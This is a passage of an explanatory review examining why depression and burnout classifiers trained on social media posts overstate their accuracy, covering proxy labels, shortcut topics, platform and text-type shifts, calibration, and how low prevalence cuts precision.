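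The groups also differed by platform, which the paper doesn't discuss. Of the patients, 83% supplied a Facebook archive, compared with 58% of the controls. A program that labelled every Facebook user a patient and every Twitter user healthy would have an AUC of 0.62 on the whole study group without using any words about mental health. This imbalance may have raised the patient model's score. It may have lowered the proxy models' scores, because a model trained on Twitter could easily give higher scores to Twitter archives, where controls are overrepresented. A model that did only this would have an AUC of 0.38, which matches the self-report model's score but is well above the follower model's 0.20.

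The patient model also had the advantage of being tested on cases from the same recruitment as its training cases. Its 0.82 is therefore an internal score, and the study doesn't show how well the model would do at another hospital.

The proxy models clearly failed, but the cause is less clear. The error analysis is good evidence that the labels were a large part of it. A cleaner test would compare proxy-labelled and diagnosed people on the same platform. As a similar routine check, Shani and Stade suggest collecting a clinical measure for at least a subsample of the people in a proxy dataset and seeing how well it agrees with the proxy labels.

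### Comparison groups that give the answer away

Even with perfect labels, researchers still have to choose whom to compare the cases with. If the depressed people write in a depression forum and the controls write in a cooking forum, a classifier can score almost perfectly by detecting whether a post is about cooking. Such a feature is called a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the condition.

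Pirina and Çöltekin (2018), in *Identifying depression on Reddit*, measured how much the choice of depressed and control posts affects a classifier's performance. They trained support vector machines, which used short sequences of letters and words, on different pairings of depressed and control posts, with 400 posts in each group. They then tested every version on a more realistic set of 800 posts.

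Half of the test posts came from people who had written something like "I was just diagnosed with depression" in Reddit's depression forum. The researchers used what these people had posted elsewhere on Reddit within a month of that post, leaving out closely related forums such as the one on anxiety. The other half came from people who had posted in the same range of forums but not in the depression forum during the study period. A classifier tested on this set has to recognise depression in posts about other things.

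| Depressed posts from | Control posts from | Internal F1 | F1 on the realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression forum on Reddit | Breast-cancer forum | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Depression forum on Reddit | Family and friendship forums | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Depression forum on Reddit | Other forums, people with no sign of a diagnosis | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| Older depression support forums | Forums not about depression | 0.95 | 0.64 |
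| Other forums, people who reported a diagnosis | Other forums, people with no sign of a diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The classifier with the highest internal score, 0.99, was close to useless on the realistic test, where its F1 was 0.57. Pirina and Çöltekin report that precision and recall were fairly balanced, so it was right about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Flagging every post would have given an F1 of 0.67, and only the classifier with the lowest internal score matched that.

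Choosing better controls is a common response to results like these, but it didn't improve the test score here. The researchers had added the family and friendship forums because people there also write about personal troubles. The third and last rows use the same kind of controls, so comparing them shows the effect of changing only the depressed posts. F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.67 when those posts came from depressed people writing elsewhere instead of from a depression forum. As long as every positive example is about depression, a classifier can learn to recognize the topic, whatever the controls write about.

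Topic is a far weaker clue in a staff survey or a clinic's intake form, because everybody answers the same question. The last row is therefore the closest to clinical use, although 0.67 may understate what is possible. Nobody checked the self-reports by hand, so some of the "depressed" writers probably weren't depressed, and a single post asking for help with a video game may not reflect its writer's mood. The classifier trained on older support forums did better than the other forum-trained ones even though its texts weren't from Reddit, a result that Pirina and Çöltekin call interesting but don't explain.

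### Can a better model or better posts avoid the shortcut?

Pirina and Çöltekin used simple classifiers, and a language model might depend less on topic. In *Decoding Linguistic Nuances in Mental Health Text Classification Using Expressive Narrative Stories* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues paired 1,076 posts from a forum on anxiety and depression with two sets of controls. One set came from cooking and healthy-eating forums. The other consisted of personal stories from sources such as a relationship forum and a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel.

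With the cooking controls, BERT and naive Bayes, an old method that just combines word frequencies, were both right 99% of the time. We learn little about a model from 99% accuracy against recipes if counting words does equally well. With the personal stories, BERT's accuracy fell to 96% and that of naive Bayes to 93% or 94%.

Tang and colleagues then deleted ten telltale words and their variants from the test posts, or replaced them with "nothing". This significantly affected the simple classifiers and MentalBERT, a version of BERT adapted to mental-health text, but hardly affected ordinary BERT when the controls were personal stories. They take this as a sign that BERT picks up subtler features of language. It may, but it could also have relied on other words, since a post in a depression forum usually has plenty of others that reveal its topic. All the depression test posts came from the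 same forum as the training posts. Pirina and Çöltekin's classifiers also had internal scores above 0.9, but most could barely recognise depression in posts from other sources.

Another approach is to change which posts classifiers are trained on. In *Improving Mental Health Classifier Generalization with Pre-diagnosis Data*, Liu, Biester and Mihalcea (2023) observe that classifiers tend to learn direct discussion of mental health instead of subtler signs of depression. People have more to say about diagnoses, therapists and side effects after they have been diagnosed and treated, so the researchers trained classifiers only on what people had written before their diagnosis. Many types of classifier then performed better on a dataset with labels from an outside survey.

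The survey labels make this a stronger test than one that uses more self-reports. But the earlier posts used for training still come from a positive group in which everyone later announced a diagnosis publicly. Some of them will have discussed their depression online for years before seeing a doctor.

Alhamed, Ive and Specia, in *Classifying Social Media Users before and after Depression Diagnosis*, compare people's posts from before and after diagnosis instead of using a separate control group. A classifier then can't use a lifelong habit, such as swearing or posting about football, as a shortcut, because the habit appears in both periods. But talk of treatment becomes a very good clue again, since most of it comes after the diagnosis. Anything else that changed in the meantime, from the person's job to the news, can also separate the two periods.

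### When the keyword itself is ambiguous

Researchers have no reliable equivalent of "I was diagnosed with depression" for burnout, so the obvious way to collect posts is to search for the word. In *Inferring Mental Burnout Discourse Across Reddit Communities*, Sabri, Pham and colleagues (2024) collected 297,623 posts from 2014 to 2022 this way. They read a random sample of 2,330 and found that 37.6% had nothing to do with mental health, including one about a gaming laptop whose power input had burned out.

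A dataset that used the keyword as its label would therefore be wrong more than a third of the time. The researchers trained a small version of BERT to tell the senses apart, and it reached an F1 of 0.86. GPT-4 reached 0.80 with instructions but no training on the task.

This solves the laptop problem, but two others remain. Only 42% of the posts about mental burnout in the sample concerned paid work or education. The rest were about hobbies, relationships, chronic pain, or unpaid work such as caring for a grandparent. Those people may be exhausted, but they don't fit the World Health Organization's work-based definition of burnout, and an inventory about work wouldn't measure what they describe. Sabri and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier also can't find people who describe burnout without naming it. That could include nearly everyone with burnout in a survey that asks how people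 feel when they get up.

The team used a second classifier to sort the posts by context. Unpaid and other unrecognised work made up 15.8% of the mental-burnout posts that the researchers had labelled by hand, but only 2.4% of those that the classifier labelled in the full collection. If the hand-labelled sample was random, the classifier missed most of the posts about such work, even though its F1 was 0.84 on held-out posts from the same search.

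### How a self-reported diagnosis ages

Labels in a dataset usually stay fixed even though depression comes and goes. Someone who announced a diagnosis in 2013 may count as depressed in every post from 2010 to 2020. A PHQ-9 score covers only two weeks, and Shani and Stade point out that symptoms can cross the diagnostic threshold in either direction from one week to the next.

Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *Then and Now*, revisited a widely used 2015 Twitter dataset whose depressed group consists of people who had reported a diagnosis. They collected newer tweets from the same accounts and divided the old and new tweets into three three-year periods. For each person and period, they selected up to 30 tweets that had most pushed a classifier towards "depressed". An annotator then read these tweets and noted whether they contained evidence of depression, based mainly on the official diagnostic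 criteria.

| Period | Depressed group: at least some evidence | Depressed group: strong evidence | AUC of a classifier trained and tested in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 76% | 63% | 0.71 |
| 2015–2018 | 46% | 26% | 0.66 |
| 2018–2021 | 39% | 20% | 0.68 |

The evidence fell by about half, but the classifiers got only slightly worse, which is odd. Suppose a classifier could recognise only the people whose tweets showed some evidence of depression, and guessed about the rest. To reach an AUC of 0.71 in the first period, it would need about 0.78 on the people with evidence. By the last period, with the evidence down to 39%, its overall AUC should have been about 0.61, but the actual figure was 0.68.

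One explanation is that the annotator missed signs of depression. The annotator was a doctoral student in computer science who saw only a small selection of tweets and agreed only moderately with two other readers. Depression can also show in ways that people overlook, such as more frequent use of "I" and "me".

Harrigian and Dredze are more worried about the other explanation, that the classifiers had partly learned to recognise a type of person. People in the depressed group tended to overshare. They tweeted about sex, family conflicts and drugs, and argued with strangers. Someone who is comfortable announcing a diagnosis on Twitter may be comfortable doing all of this, ill or well, and such habits could outlast an episode of depression. The depressed group also included more fans of the singers Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, apparently because the mental health of young celebrities was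 a topic at the time, while the control group's tweets included more daily horoscopes. The researchers filtered such tweets out before measuring the AUCs in the table, but a project that hadn't noticed them would have got higher scores without being any better at detecting depression.

The control group also included people who may have been depressed. In the first period, 3 of 83 controls (4%) showed strong evidence of depression and 15 (18%) showed at least some, as one would expect from a random sample of the public. Harrigian and Dredze recommend recording when each diagnosis took place and choosing controls who resemble the cases in age, interests and personality. They don't advise giving up on self-reports, since three quarters of the depressed group did show evidence of depression around the time of the original collection. They also don't think that newer posts are automatically better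 for training. Although newer posts are closer to the language a classifier will be used on, the label may no longer be true of the people who wrote them.

### Facebook posts linked to medical records

Online language can still carry clinical signal. The best evidence for this comes from Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*. They asked patients in the emergency department of a large American city hospital for access to their Facebook posts and medical records. The final sample had 114 patients with a recorded diagnosis of depression and 569 without one.

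The design avoids several of the problems above. The labels came from medical records, not online announcements, and the controls were patients at the same hospital who posted on the same platform. For each depressed patient, the researchers picked five controls and used only what all six had written before the date of the depressed patient's first recorded diagnosis. The cutoff excluded most talk of treatment, and the five-to-one ratio made 17% of the sample depressed, which is much closer to real life than 50%.

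The model used words, two-word phrases and 200 topics (groups of words that tend to occur together), and reached an AUC of 0.69. Age, sex and race alone gave 0.57, and the length and frequency of posts gave 0.59. In a smaller group of 307 patients with enough recent posts, posts from the six months just before diagnosis gave 0.72. Posts from a six-month window that ended three months before diagnosis gave 0.62, which is better than chance.

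That is far below the follower model's 0.95, and far more believable. It is also close to what Harrigian and Dredze found on Twitter after filtering out the obvious giveaways. The language that predicted depression also makes clinical sense, with more use of "I" and "me" and more words about sadness, loneliness, hostility and physical pain.

Eichstaedt and colleagues write that their model performs about as well as screening questionnaires, but the questionnaire results came from a different study, which checked the questionnaires against insurance claims in elderly patients. Claims and hospital records miss many people with depression, so a questionnaire that correctly identifies an unrecorded case is counted as giving a false positive.

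Medical records aren't a perfect label for the Facebook model either. The researchers note that a depression code can mean only that a patient mentioned a history of depression. They also removed 76 people from the pool of possible controls because they had related diagnoses or took antidepressants without a depression code. This makes the control group cleaner, but it also makes the task easier than it would be in a clinic, where these are the patients who are hard to classify. The AUC of 0.69 comes from cross-validation, so the model was not tested on data from another hospital or on another kind of text.

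The patients who took part were also a select group. Of the 11,224 people the team approached, 2,903 agreed to share their data and 1,175 managed to log in to Facebook. Volunteers may differ from other patients in relevant ways. *Examining the Role of Mood Patterns in Predicting Self-Reported Depressive symptoms* (2020), another study of Facebook users, had participants with relatively high depression scores, and its researchers suspect that people with depression are more curious about such studies.

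Sound labels are also slow to collect. Recruitment in the emergency department took 26 months and produced 114 usable cases of depression.

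## How platform and type of text change the language

Eichstaedt and colleagues trained and tested their model only on Facebook posts. A hospital would probably want to run it on intake forms or doctors' notes, where the same symptom can be described quite differently.

### One symptom in three texts

The three texts below are fictional. They concern the same exhausted woman in the same month.

- A post in a depression forum: "Does the tiredness ever go away? I was diagnosed with depression in March and the sertraline hasn't touched it. I sleep ten hours and wake up feeling like I never went to bed. Yesterday I sat in the car outside work for forty minutes because I couldn't face going in. I'm so sick of being like this."
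- Her answer to a staff survey that asks how she feels when she gets up on a normal weekday: "Tired mostly. Takes a while to get going."
- Her doctor's note: "34F, sertraline since Mar. C/o fatigue 3/12, unrefreshed by sleep. Denies anhedonia, no SI. FHx depression (mother). Bloods NAD."

Spelled out, the note describes a 34-year-old woman who has taken sertraline, an antidepressant, since March and reports three months of fatigue. She has no anhedonia (loss of interest in things) and no suicidal thoughts. Her blood tests are normal, and her mother has had depression.

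The forum post is the easy case. She is writing for strangers with the same illness, so she readily names the illness and the drug, and she has room to describe the morning in the car. Six of the post's 57 words are "I" or "I'm".

The survey answer has eight words and no "I". More frequent use of "I" was one of the signs of depression in the Facebook study, but its absence here only reflects how people tend to drop it when filling in forms. The answer's meaning also depends on the question. A classifier that receives only the answer can't tell that "tired" refers to weekday mornings, about which many of her healthy colleagues would write the same. She doesn't mention depression, since nobody asked about it and her employer might read the answer.

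The word "depression" in the doctor's note refers to the patient's mother, and the note mentions anhedonia and suicidal ideas only to record that the patient doesn't have them. BERT can learn that "denies" reverses what follows, but only from training texts that show this, and hardly anybody in a forum writes that they deny anhedonia. A forum-trained classifier would therefore probably misread the note, and it would probably miss the survey answer because the answer gives it too little to work with.

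### Between Twitter and Reddit, and within Reddit

Researchers have mostly studied smaller moves than these, from one social media site to another. In 2020, Harrigian and colleagues ran an early systematic test with classifiers that detect depression in individuals. Their published code covers five datasets, two from Twitter, which the code merges, and three from Reddit. One of the Reddit datasets is restricted by topic, and another is the collection of about 9,000 people with self-reported depression. The third is *SMHD* (2018), which pairs Reddit users who have various mental health conditions with matched controls and is up to a hundred times the size of earlier resources of its kind.

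Harrigian and colleagues found that performance dropped substantially between platforms. They also found several confounding factors that can make researchers overestimate how well a classifier works. If these factors inflated a classifier's score on the platform it was trained on, part of the drop on a new platform comes from that inflation rather than from the new platform's language.

Performance can also drop without a change of platform. *Cross-evaluation of social mining for classification of depressed online personas* (Trifan and Oliveira, 2021) used two Reddit datasets, both built from self-reported diagnoses, with the posts that announced the diagnosis removed. The larger dataset, which Harrigian and colleagues also used, has 9,000 people. The smaller has 137 depressed users and 755 controls. The table gives F1 scores for three simple classifiers based on word frequencies.

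| Classifier | Trained and tested on the large set | Trained on the large set, tested on the small set | Trained and tested on the small set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Passive-aggressive classifier | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

All three classifiers did worse on the small set than on the large one. But the support vector machine and the passive-aggressive classifier did at least about as well on the small set when trained on the large set as when trained on the small set itself. This comparison is rough, because the middle column shows results on the whole small set and the last column on only part of it. For these two classifiers, the small set may be harder, or too small to learn from. Only naive Bayes clearly did worse because of the move between sets.

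The two datasets also differ in which group wrote more. In the training part of the large set, depressed users had written about 70,000 words each on average, more than three times as much as the controls. In the small set, they had written less than the controls, about 16,000 words against 21,000. A classifier trained on the large set that had learned anything related to how much people write would make errors on the small set because of how each team collected its users.

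Trifan and Oliveira then took a model trained on the large set and tested it on single posts about postnatal depression, with posts from a parenting forum as controls. Its precision was 0.95, but its recall was only 0.43. Its F1 score was 0.60, while classifiers trained on such posts reached up to 0.90. Those classifiers' scores are inflated, though, because the control posts excluded any mention of depression and the test posts still contained the word. All the posts came from Reddit, but the model had been trained on years of posts per person and was tested on one post at a time.

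Platforms differ in what people discuss as well as in how they write. *MATCHA* (2026) presents a Chinese social media dataset covering several disorders and compares its posting hours, symptoms and life events with those in English-language data. Groups with different disorders on the same platform generally resembled each other more than groups on different platforms did. Language, platform and the programs that detected the symptoms all change together in this comparison, so we can't tell which of them matters.

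### An AUC of 0.98 that fell to 0.60

The largest drop comes from a study of newer classifiers, *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (Pall and Yadav, 2026). Pall and Yadav fine-tuned four language models on 35,556 posts from a collection on Kaggle, a website where people share datasets. Each post was labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress. They tested the models on 7,620 held-out posts from the same collection, as well as on 6,257 Reddit comments and 2,883 tweets.

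Two of the models, BERT and its later variant RoBERTa, had only general pretraining. Other developers had already trained Emotion-DistilRoBERTa, a smaller variant, and GoEmotions-RoBERTa to recognise emotions. GoEmotions-RoBERTa was trained on the same collection of Reddit comments that supplied the test, so Pall and Yadav don't count its Reddit result as independent. They group Emotion-DistilRoBERTa with BERT and RoBERTa, but its earlier training also included that collection, among others, so its Reddit result isn't fully independent either.

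For each model, the AUC in the table is the mean of four values, each measuring how well the model separated one label from the other three. The last two columns show results after further training on a few hundred examples from the new platform.

| Model | Internal AUC | AUC on Reddit | AUC on Twitter | Reddit, after further training | Twitter, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.984 | 0.645 | 0.596 | 0.819 | 0.770 |
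| RoBERTa | 0.987 | 0.637 | 0.603 | 0.862 | 0.805 |
| Emotion-DistilRoBERTa | 0.983 | 0.685 | 0.611 | 0.846 | 0.961 |
| GoEmotions-RoBERTa | 0.985 | 0.703 | 0.605 | 0.925 | 0.822 |

Pall and Yadav describe the losses as 30% to 40% of the internal AUC, which understates them because random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. BERT's margin above 0.5 shrank by 70% on Reddit and 80% on Twitter.

The four models' accuracy on Reddit is between 75% and 79%. A program that always answers "normal" would be right more often than any of them, since the F1 that the researchers report for it implies that about 81% of the comments have that label.

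RoBERTa applied the depression label to roughly 7.5% of the Reddit comments, about one-seventh of its rate on the Kaggle posts. That was close to the true share of 6.6%, but the model mostly applied the label to the wrong comments. Its recall for depression fell by 83 percentage points, to 17% at most, and this wasn't simply because it used the label less often.

### High confidence and few correct answers

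A classifier can rank texts well and still give wrong probabilities. A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the texts it labels with 80% confidence have that label. To measure calibration, Pall and Yadav sorted each model's predictions into ten groups by confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and averaged the differences, weighted by group size. This average is called the expected calibration error, and it is 0 for perfect calibration.

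Calibration error was about 0.06 on the Kaggle posts, 0.20 to 0.23 on Reddit, and 0.50 to 0.54 on Twitter. RoBERTa was right about 46% of the time on Twitter, with an error of 0.51. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence there was around 97%. A clinic that trusted only predictions with confidence above 90% would have had little protection from its mistakes.

Temperature scaling can reduce a model's overconfidence with little computation. A model produces one raw score per label, and a formula turns these scores into percentages. Temperature scaling first divides all the raw scores by the same number, called the temperature. Suppose the four scores are 6, 1, 0 and 0. The formula gives the first label 99%. With a temperature of 8, the scores become 0.75, 0.125, 0 and 0, and the first label still ranks highest but gets only 40%.

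The researchers chose each temperature using 10% of the new platform's labelled texts (625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets). The best temperatures were between 3 and 10, with the highest for Twitter. Average calibration error fell from 0.364 to 0.044.

This repair only stopped the models from giving high probabilities to poor guesses, since the AUC hardly changed. That could still help a clinic, because staff could at least see that a classifier giving 40% to everything isn't ready for use.

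Pall and Yadav then used the same few hundred texts to fine-tune the models instead, with three more passes of training, and tested them on the other 90%. AUC rose by 0.216 on average, or by 0.197 without the largest gain (Emotion-DistilRoBERTa on Twitter). They ran each experiment only once for each model and platform, so the individual figures could shift with another run, but all eight gains were large. Temperature scaling still gave better-calibrated probabilities in seven of the eight cases. A developer could do both, ideally with separate examples for each.

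### Was it really the platform?

Pall and Yadav attribute the failure to the shift between platforms. Several other things changed at the same time, and the labels seem the most important of them.

The Reddit comments and tweets had been labelled for emotion, not mental health, and the researchers converted those labels into mental-health categories. On Reddit, sadness, grief, remorse and disappointment became depression, fear and nervousness became anxiety, and anger and annoyance became stress. A comment expressing disappointment at the end of a television series would therefore be labelled as depression. A model that classified it as normal would be clinically correct but would be scored as wrong.

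To rule this out, Pall and Yadav repeated the analysis with other groupings, for example with depression, anxiety and stress merged into one class. The AUC still fell by 27% to 39%, so they concluded that the labels weren't the cause. But the groupings only merge classes, and all of them count disappointment as a sign of mental illness, so the check can't detect the problem. Two of the groupings also gave identical results to the decimal for all four models, so there were fewer separate checks than it appears. Elsewhere, they concede that settling the matter would take comments and tweets that people had labelled for clinical conditions.

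Their own results point to the labels as an explanation. GoEmotions-RoBERTa had already been trained on the Reddit collection, so the language of those comments can't have been very new to it. Yet after fine-tuning on the Kaggle posts, it scored only 0.703 on Reddit. Further fine-tuning on 625 comments with the converted labels raised this to 0.925. Emotion-DistilRoBERTa, which had already been trained to recognise emotions, rose from 0.611 to 0.961 on Twitter after fine-tuning on 286 tweets. Both increases make sense if the models could already process the texts well enough and mainly had to learn that sadness now counted as depression. The gains are therefore weaker evidence about language than they look, because the models learned the new language and the new meaning of the labels from the same few hundred examples.

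Length is another cause. The Kaggle posts averaged 118 words, the Reddit comments 14 and the tweets 19. The models processed only the first 64 tokens of each text (a token is a word or a piece of one). This limit cut off the end of 59% of the Kaggle test posts but none of the Reddit comments. So the models learned from the openings of long posts, where people often introduce themselves and their problem, and then had to classify single remarks, some of which contain too little for anybody to judge. Cutting the Kaggle test posts to 14 words would show how far the AUC falls with the platform and labels unchanged.

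The Kaggle collection itself pools posts from several social media sites, so calling this a move between platforms is also slightly misleading. If some sites supplied mostly depressed posts and others mostly normal ones, a model could have reached 0.98 partly by identifying which site a post came from, much like the classifiers that learned to tell a depression forum from a cooking forum. The share of posts labelled as depression also fell from 57% in the Kaggle collection to 7% in the Reddit comments, which affects F1 and calibration much more than AUC.

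The researchers also measured how strongly a small change in each word's numerical representation would affect each model's output, and listed the ten most influential words per label on each platform. With four models and four labels, there were 16 pairs of lists to compare between any two platforms. Between the Kaggle posts and Twitter, 14 of the 16 pairs had no words in common. Between the Kaggle posts and Reddit, eight pairs had no words in common, and the rest shared no more than three. Between Reddit and Twitter, 14 pairs shared at least one word.

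The near-zero overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because each list came from only 200 texts per platform and a word can't be influential in texts where it doesn't occur. Pall and Yadav also warn that this way of measuring influence is unreliable. Their comparison with 45 terms from diagnostic descriptions and clinical word lists is a bit more informative. Up to three of a model's top ten words on the Kaggle posts were among these terms, but none were on Reddit or Twitter. This is consistent with a model having learned some clinical vocabulary that people on Reddit and Twitter, who were sad or annoyed about something, had no reason to use.

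### The same people on Facebook and in text messages

Comparing two kinds of writing by the same people, with the same label for both, can isolate the effect of the type of text. Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Platform Difference in Facebook and Text Messages Language Use*, did this with 120 American adults. The participants shared their Facebook posts, filled in the PHQ-9 and installed an app that recorded what they typed on their phones for up to 30 days. The recording worked only on Android phones, and each person needed at least 500 words of each kind. Of the 2,796 people who took the first survey, 300 completed the phone stage.

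People who will let researchers record their typing for a month are unusual, but the study compared each person's text messages only with that person's own writing on Facebook. In text messages, which they used to make plans, participants used more personal pronouns, more common verbs, more words like "yes" and "OK", and more of the present and future tense. On Facebook, where they told people about their lives, they wrote more about leisure and achievement and used more adjectives and prepositions.

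Liu and colleagues then applied an existing depression model to both types of text. Its developers had trained it on about 28,000 Facebook users who had answered questions on depression in a personality test. The correlation between each person's model score and PHQ-9 total was 0.38 for Facebook posts and 0.29 for text messages.

The participants had written a median of 12,800 words on Facebook and 3,607 in text messages. This gap in length explains little of the difference, because the correlation was still 0.36 when the researchers cut each person's Facebook text to the length of their text messages.

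The researchers also tried a correction that needs no labels. If "I'm" makes up 2% of the words in text messages but 1% on Facebook, the correction halves each person's count of "I'm" in text messages before the counts go into the model. This reduces the weight of words that are common only because of the medium. They adjusted only words that at least five people had used in each kind of text. The correlation rose from 0.29 to 0.32, recovering a third of the drop.

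To find which words caused the drop, Liu and colleagues multiplied each word's weight in the model by the difference in how often people used it on Facebook and in text messages. Contractions such as "I'm" and "haven't" had high values. But this calculation finds words that raise or lower everyone's score, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation, though it does change who crosses a fixed threshold. If "I'm" raises the depression score and everyone writes it twice as often in text messages, a screening program that flagged the right number of Facebook users will flag too many texters.

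With only 120 people, the evidence for the drop is not very strong. The 95% range for the text-message correlation runs from about 0.12 to 0.45, which includes the higher correlation of 0.38. A stricter test, which accounts for both correlations coming from the same people, would find the gap of 0.09 significant only if people's two scores correlated at about 0.86 or higher. Scores from the shortened and full Facebook text correlated at 0.86, and text-message scores are unlikely to have matched Facebook scores that closely.

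The researchers also seem to have changed their minds. In the first version of the paper, they called for corrections whenever a model moves between platforms. They later retitled it *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization of Language-Based Predictive Models*. By then they had tested eight models, for characteristics such as age, gender and stress as well as depression. For six of the models, the correlations on Facebook and in text messages didn't differ significantly.

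So changing the type of text, while keeping the same people and label, reduced performance modestly at most. This makes it more likely that much of the large drop in performance in Pall and Yadav's study came from the changed labels and the very short texts. The result is less reassuring about surveys, because the model still had thousands of words from each person, while a survey answer like "Tired mostly. Takes a while to get going" has eight.

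### Medical software on patients' own words

Tools built for clinical text can also fail on online text. MetaMap, a program from the US National Library of Medicine, finds medical terms in a text and links them to a catalogue of more than 1.3 million concepts. Its developers built it for journal articles and clinical notes. In *Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text*, Park, Hartzler and colleagues (2015) ran it on 9,657 posts from an online forum for cancer patients and their families.

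MetaMap made 383,572 links. The researchers read samples of its output to identify the kinds of errors it made, then wrote a program to detect them automatically. The program marked almost half of the links as faulty, and about 83% of those were in fact errors, so roughly four in ten links were probably wrong.

More than 80% of the errors were words that MetaMap had linked to the wrong meaning. It mapped "I'd" to "incision and drainage" and "hi" to Hawaii or a gene. It also mapped "apt", short for appointment, to a chemical, and the "12pm" in "4:12pm" to a dental prosthesis. The pronoun "I" caused errors too, which is a problem for research on depression. Other errors occurred because MetaMap split phrases that belong together. It recognised "feeling sick" as one concept but divided "feeling great" into "emotions" and "large".

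Missed terms made up only 2% of the errors. These included misspellings such as "byopsi" and the forum's own abbreviations, some of which were ambiguous. "BC" could mean breast cancer, blood count or "before cancer". The figure may be low partly because it is hard for one program to detect what another has missed. Park and colleagues cite an earlier manual evaluation in which more than half of the symptoms patients entered on the website PatientsLikeMe had no match in the catalogue, because of misspellings, slang and similar problems.

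A current language model wouldn't mistake "hi" for a gene, because it was trained on millions of greetings, while MetaMap mostly looks words up. But MetaMap's errors show how much a program can depend on who its developers expected to be writing, since "I'd" in a hospital note might well mean incision and drainage.

None of these studies trains a classifier on social media and tests it on clinicians' notes or interview transcripts. Text messages, tweets and Reddit comments are all informal writing by the person concerned, and they differ less from each other than from a clinical note such as "Denies anhedonia, no SI". Shickel, Heesacker and colleagues (2017) set out to measure the difference in meaning between two kinds of text closer to clinical use, public tweets and the private journals that patients keep during online cognitive behavioural therapy. Patients write those journals in the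 first person, as people do in a forum, but for treatment and without an audience of strangers.

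## How prevalence, population and time change the results

Lower prevalence reduces a classifier's precision even when people write exactly as they do online, as in the hypothetical survey of 1,000 people. Because this effect is arithmetic, we can calculate its size before running a test.

### Precision at 50% and at 5%

The calculation needs the classifier's recall, its specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly leaves unflagged) and the prevalence. Out of N texts, prevalence × N are true cases, and the classifier flags a share of them equal to its recall. The remaining (1 − prevalence) × N texts are non-cases, and it wrongly flags a share of them equal to 1 − specificity. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N and leaves a form of Bayes' rule:

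precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a classifier's recall and specificity are both 0.90. If 500 of 1,000 texts are cases, it flags 450 of the cases and 50 of the other texts, so its precision is 0.90. If only 50 are cases, it flags 45 of the cases and 95 of the other texts, so its precision is 0.32.

A balanced test set hides this problem because it contains so few non-cases. Balanced training data also distort the scores. If a classifier is well calibrated on those data, nine in ten texts that it scores at 0.90 are cases, which is odds of 9 to 1. That score assumes starting odds of 1 to 1, but at 5% prevalence the starting odds are 1 to 19. The odds for the same text are then 9 to 19, a probability of 32%.

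Reece, Reagan and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data*, studied 105 people with depression and 99 without. They report that their models compared favourably with general practitioners' average success in diagnosing depression. But about half of the study's participants had depression, a far higher share than among a practitioner's patients, so any comparison of precision would favour the models.

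Some newer benchmarks are less balanced. *WPG-MoE* (2026), which presents a system for detecting depression from a user's posts, uses three benchmarks in which 49%, 16% and 11% of users are depressed. When datasets with such different rates are pooled, a model can score higher by recognising a text's source, as may have happened with the Kaggle posts. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (2026) measures this effect in voice recordings. Predicting depression from a recording's source alone gave an AUC of 0.70. With features from a pretrained speech model, the AUC was 0.21 higher on pooled data than on a collection left out of training. When the researchers removed people so that every collection had 19% prevalence, the AUC from source alone fell to 0.50 and the gap shrank to 0.02. Removing a similar number of people without changing the prevalence had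 almost no effect.

### What moving the threshold can repair

If the classifier was originally well calibrated, a developer who knows the new prevalence can correct its scores with the same odds calculation. The developer can also raise the threshold instead. At 5% prevalence, a text needs an uncorrected score above 0.95 before it is more likely than not to be a true case. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more true cases, and it doesn't change how the classifier ranks the texts.

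Raising a classifier's threshold improves precision more when the classifier is better at ranking cases above non-cases. Suppose the scores of cases and non-cases follow two bell curves of equal width. A classifier with recall and specificity of 0.90 then has an AUC of about 0.965. At 5% prevalence, raising its threshold until it finds only half the cases would increase its precision from 0.32 to about 0.84. A classifier with an AUC of 0.77 would reach a precision of only about 0.15 at the same recall.

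*Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 1,108 primary care visits from 2002 to 2006. In 253 of them (23%), the patient scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. The best model was GPT-OSS, a language model given instructions but no training examples, with an AUC of 0.77. At the threshold with the highest F1, its recall was 0.74 and its precision 0.40, which implies a specificity of 0.67. With the same error rates in a workforce where 5% are depressed, only about one in ten of the people flagged would be depressed.

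Questionnaires have this weakness too. Even with the accuracy it reached against semi-structured interviews, the PHQ-9 would have a precision of only 0.25 at 5% prevalence. That precision may be acceptable when a positive result leads to a conversation with a doctor, but much less so when the result goes to an employer.

### The Reddit burnout classifier

The Bern group's earlier Reddit classifier, described in *BurnoutEnsemble* (Merhbene, Nath and colleagues, 2022), is a real example. The group searched Reddit for "burnout" and its variants and hand-picked 352 first-person accounts of burnout from work or education. They took 13,216 control posts from about two dozen forums on subjects such as jokes, personal finance and teaching. They kept 30% of each class for testing, so 106 of the 4,071 test posts (2.6%) were about burnout.

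The classifier is an ensemble, a group of simple models that vote. Each of its 17 models learned from the same 246 burnout posts and from 246 control posts from one forum. The ensemble flags a post if more than 85% of the models do. Its recall was 0.93, and so was its balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and specificity. But its F1 was only 0.43. Rearranging the definition of F1 gives the precision:

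precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.43 × 0.93 / (1.86 − 0.43) = 0.28

So the ensemble found about 99 of the 106 burnout posts and wrongly flagged about 255 others. Balanced accuracy doesn't show that false positives outnumbered true positives, because it doesn't depend on prevalence.

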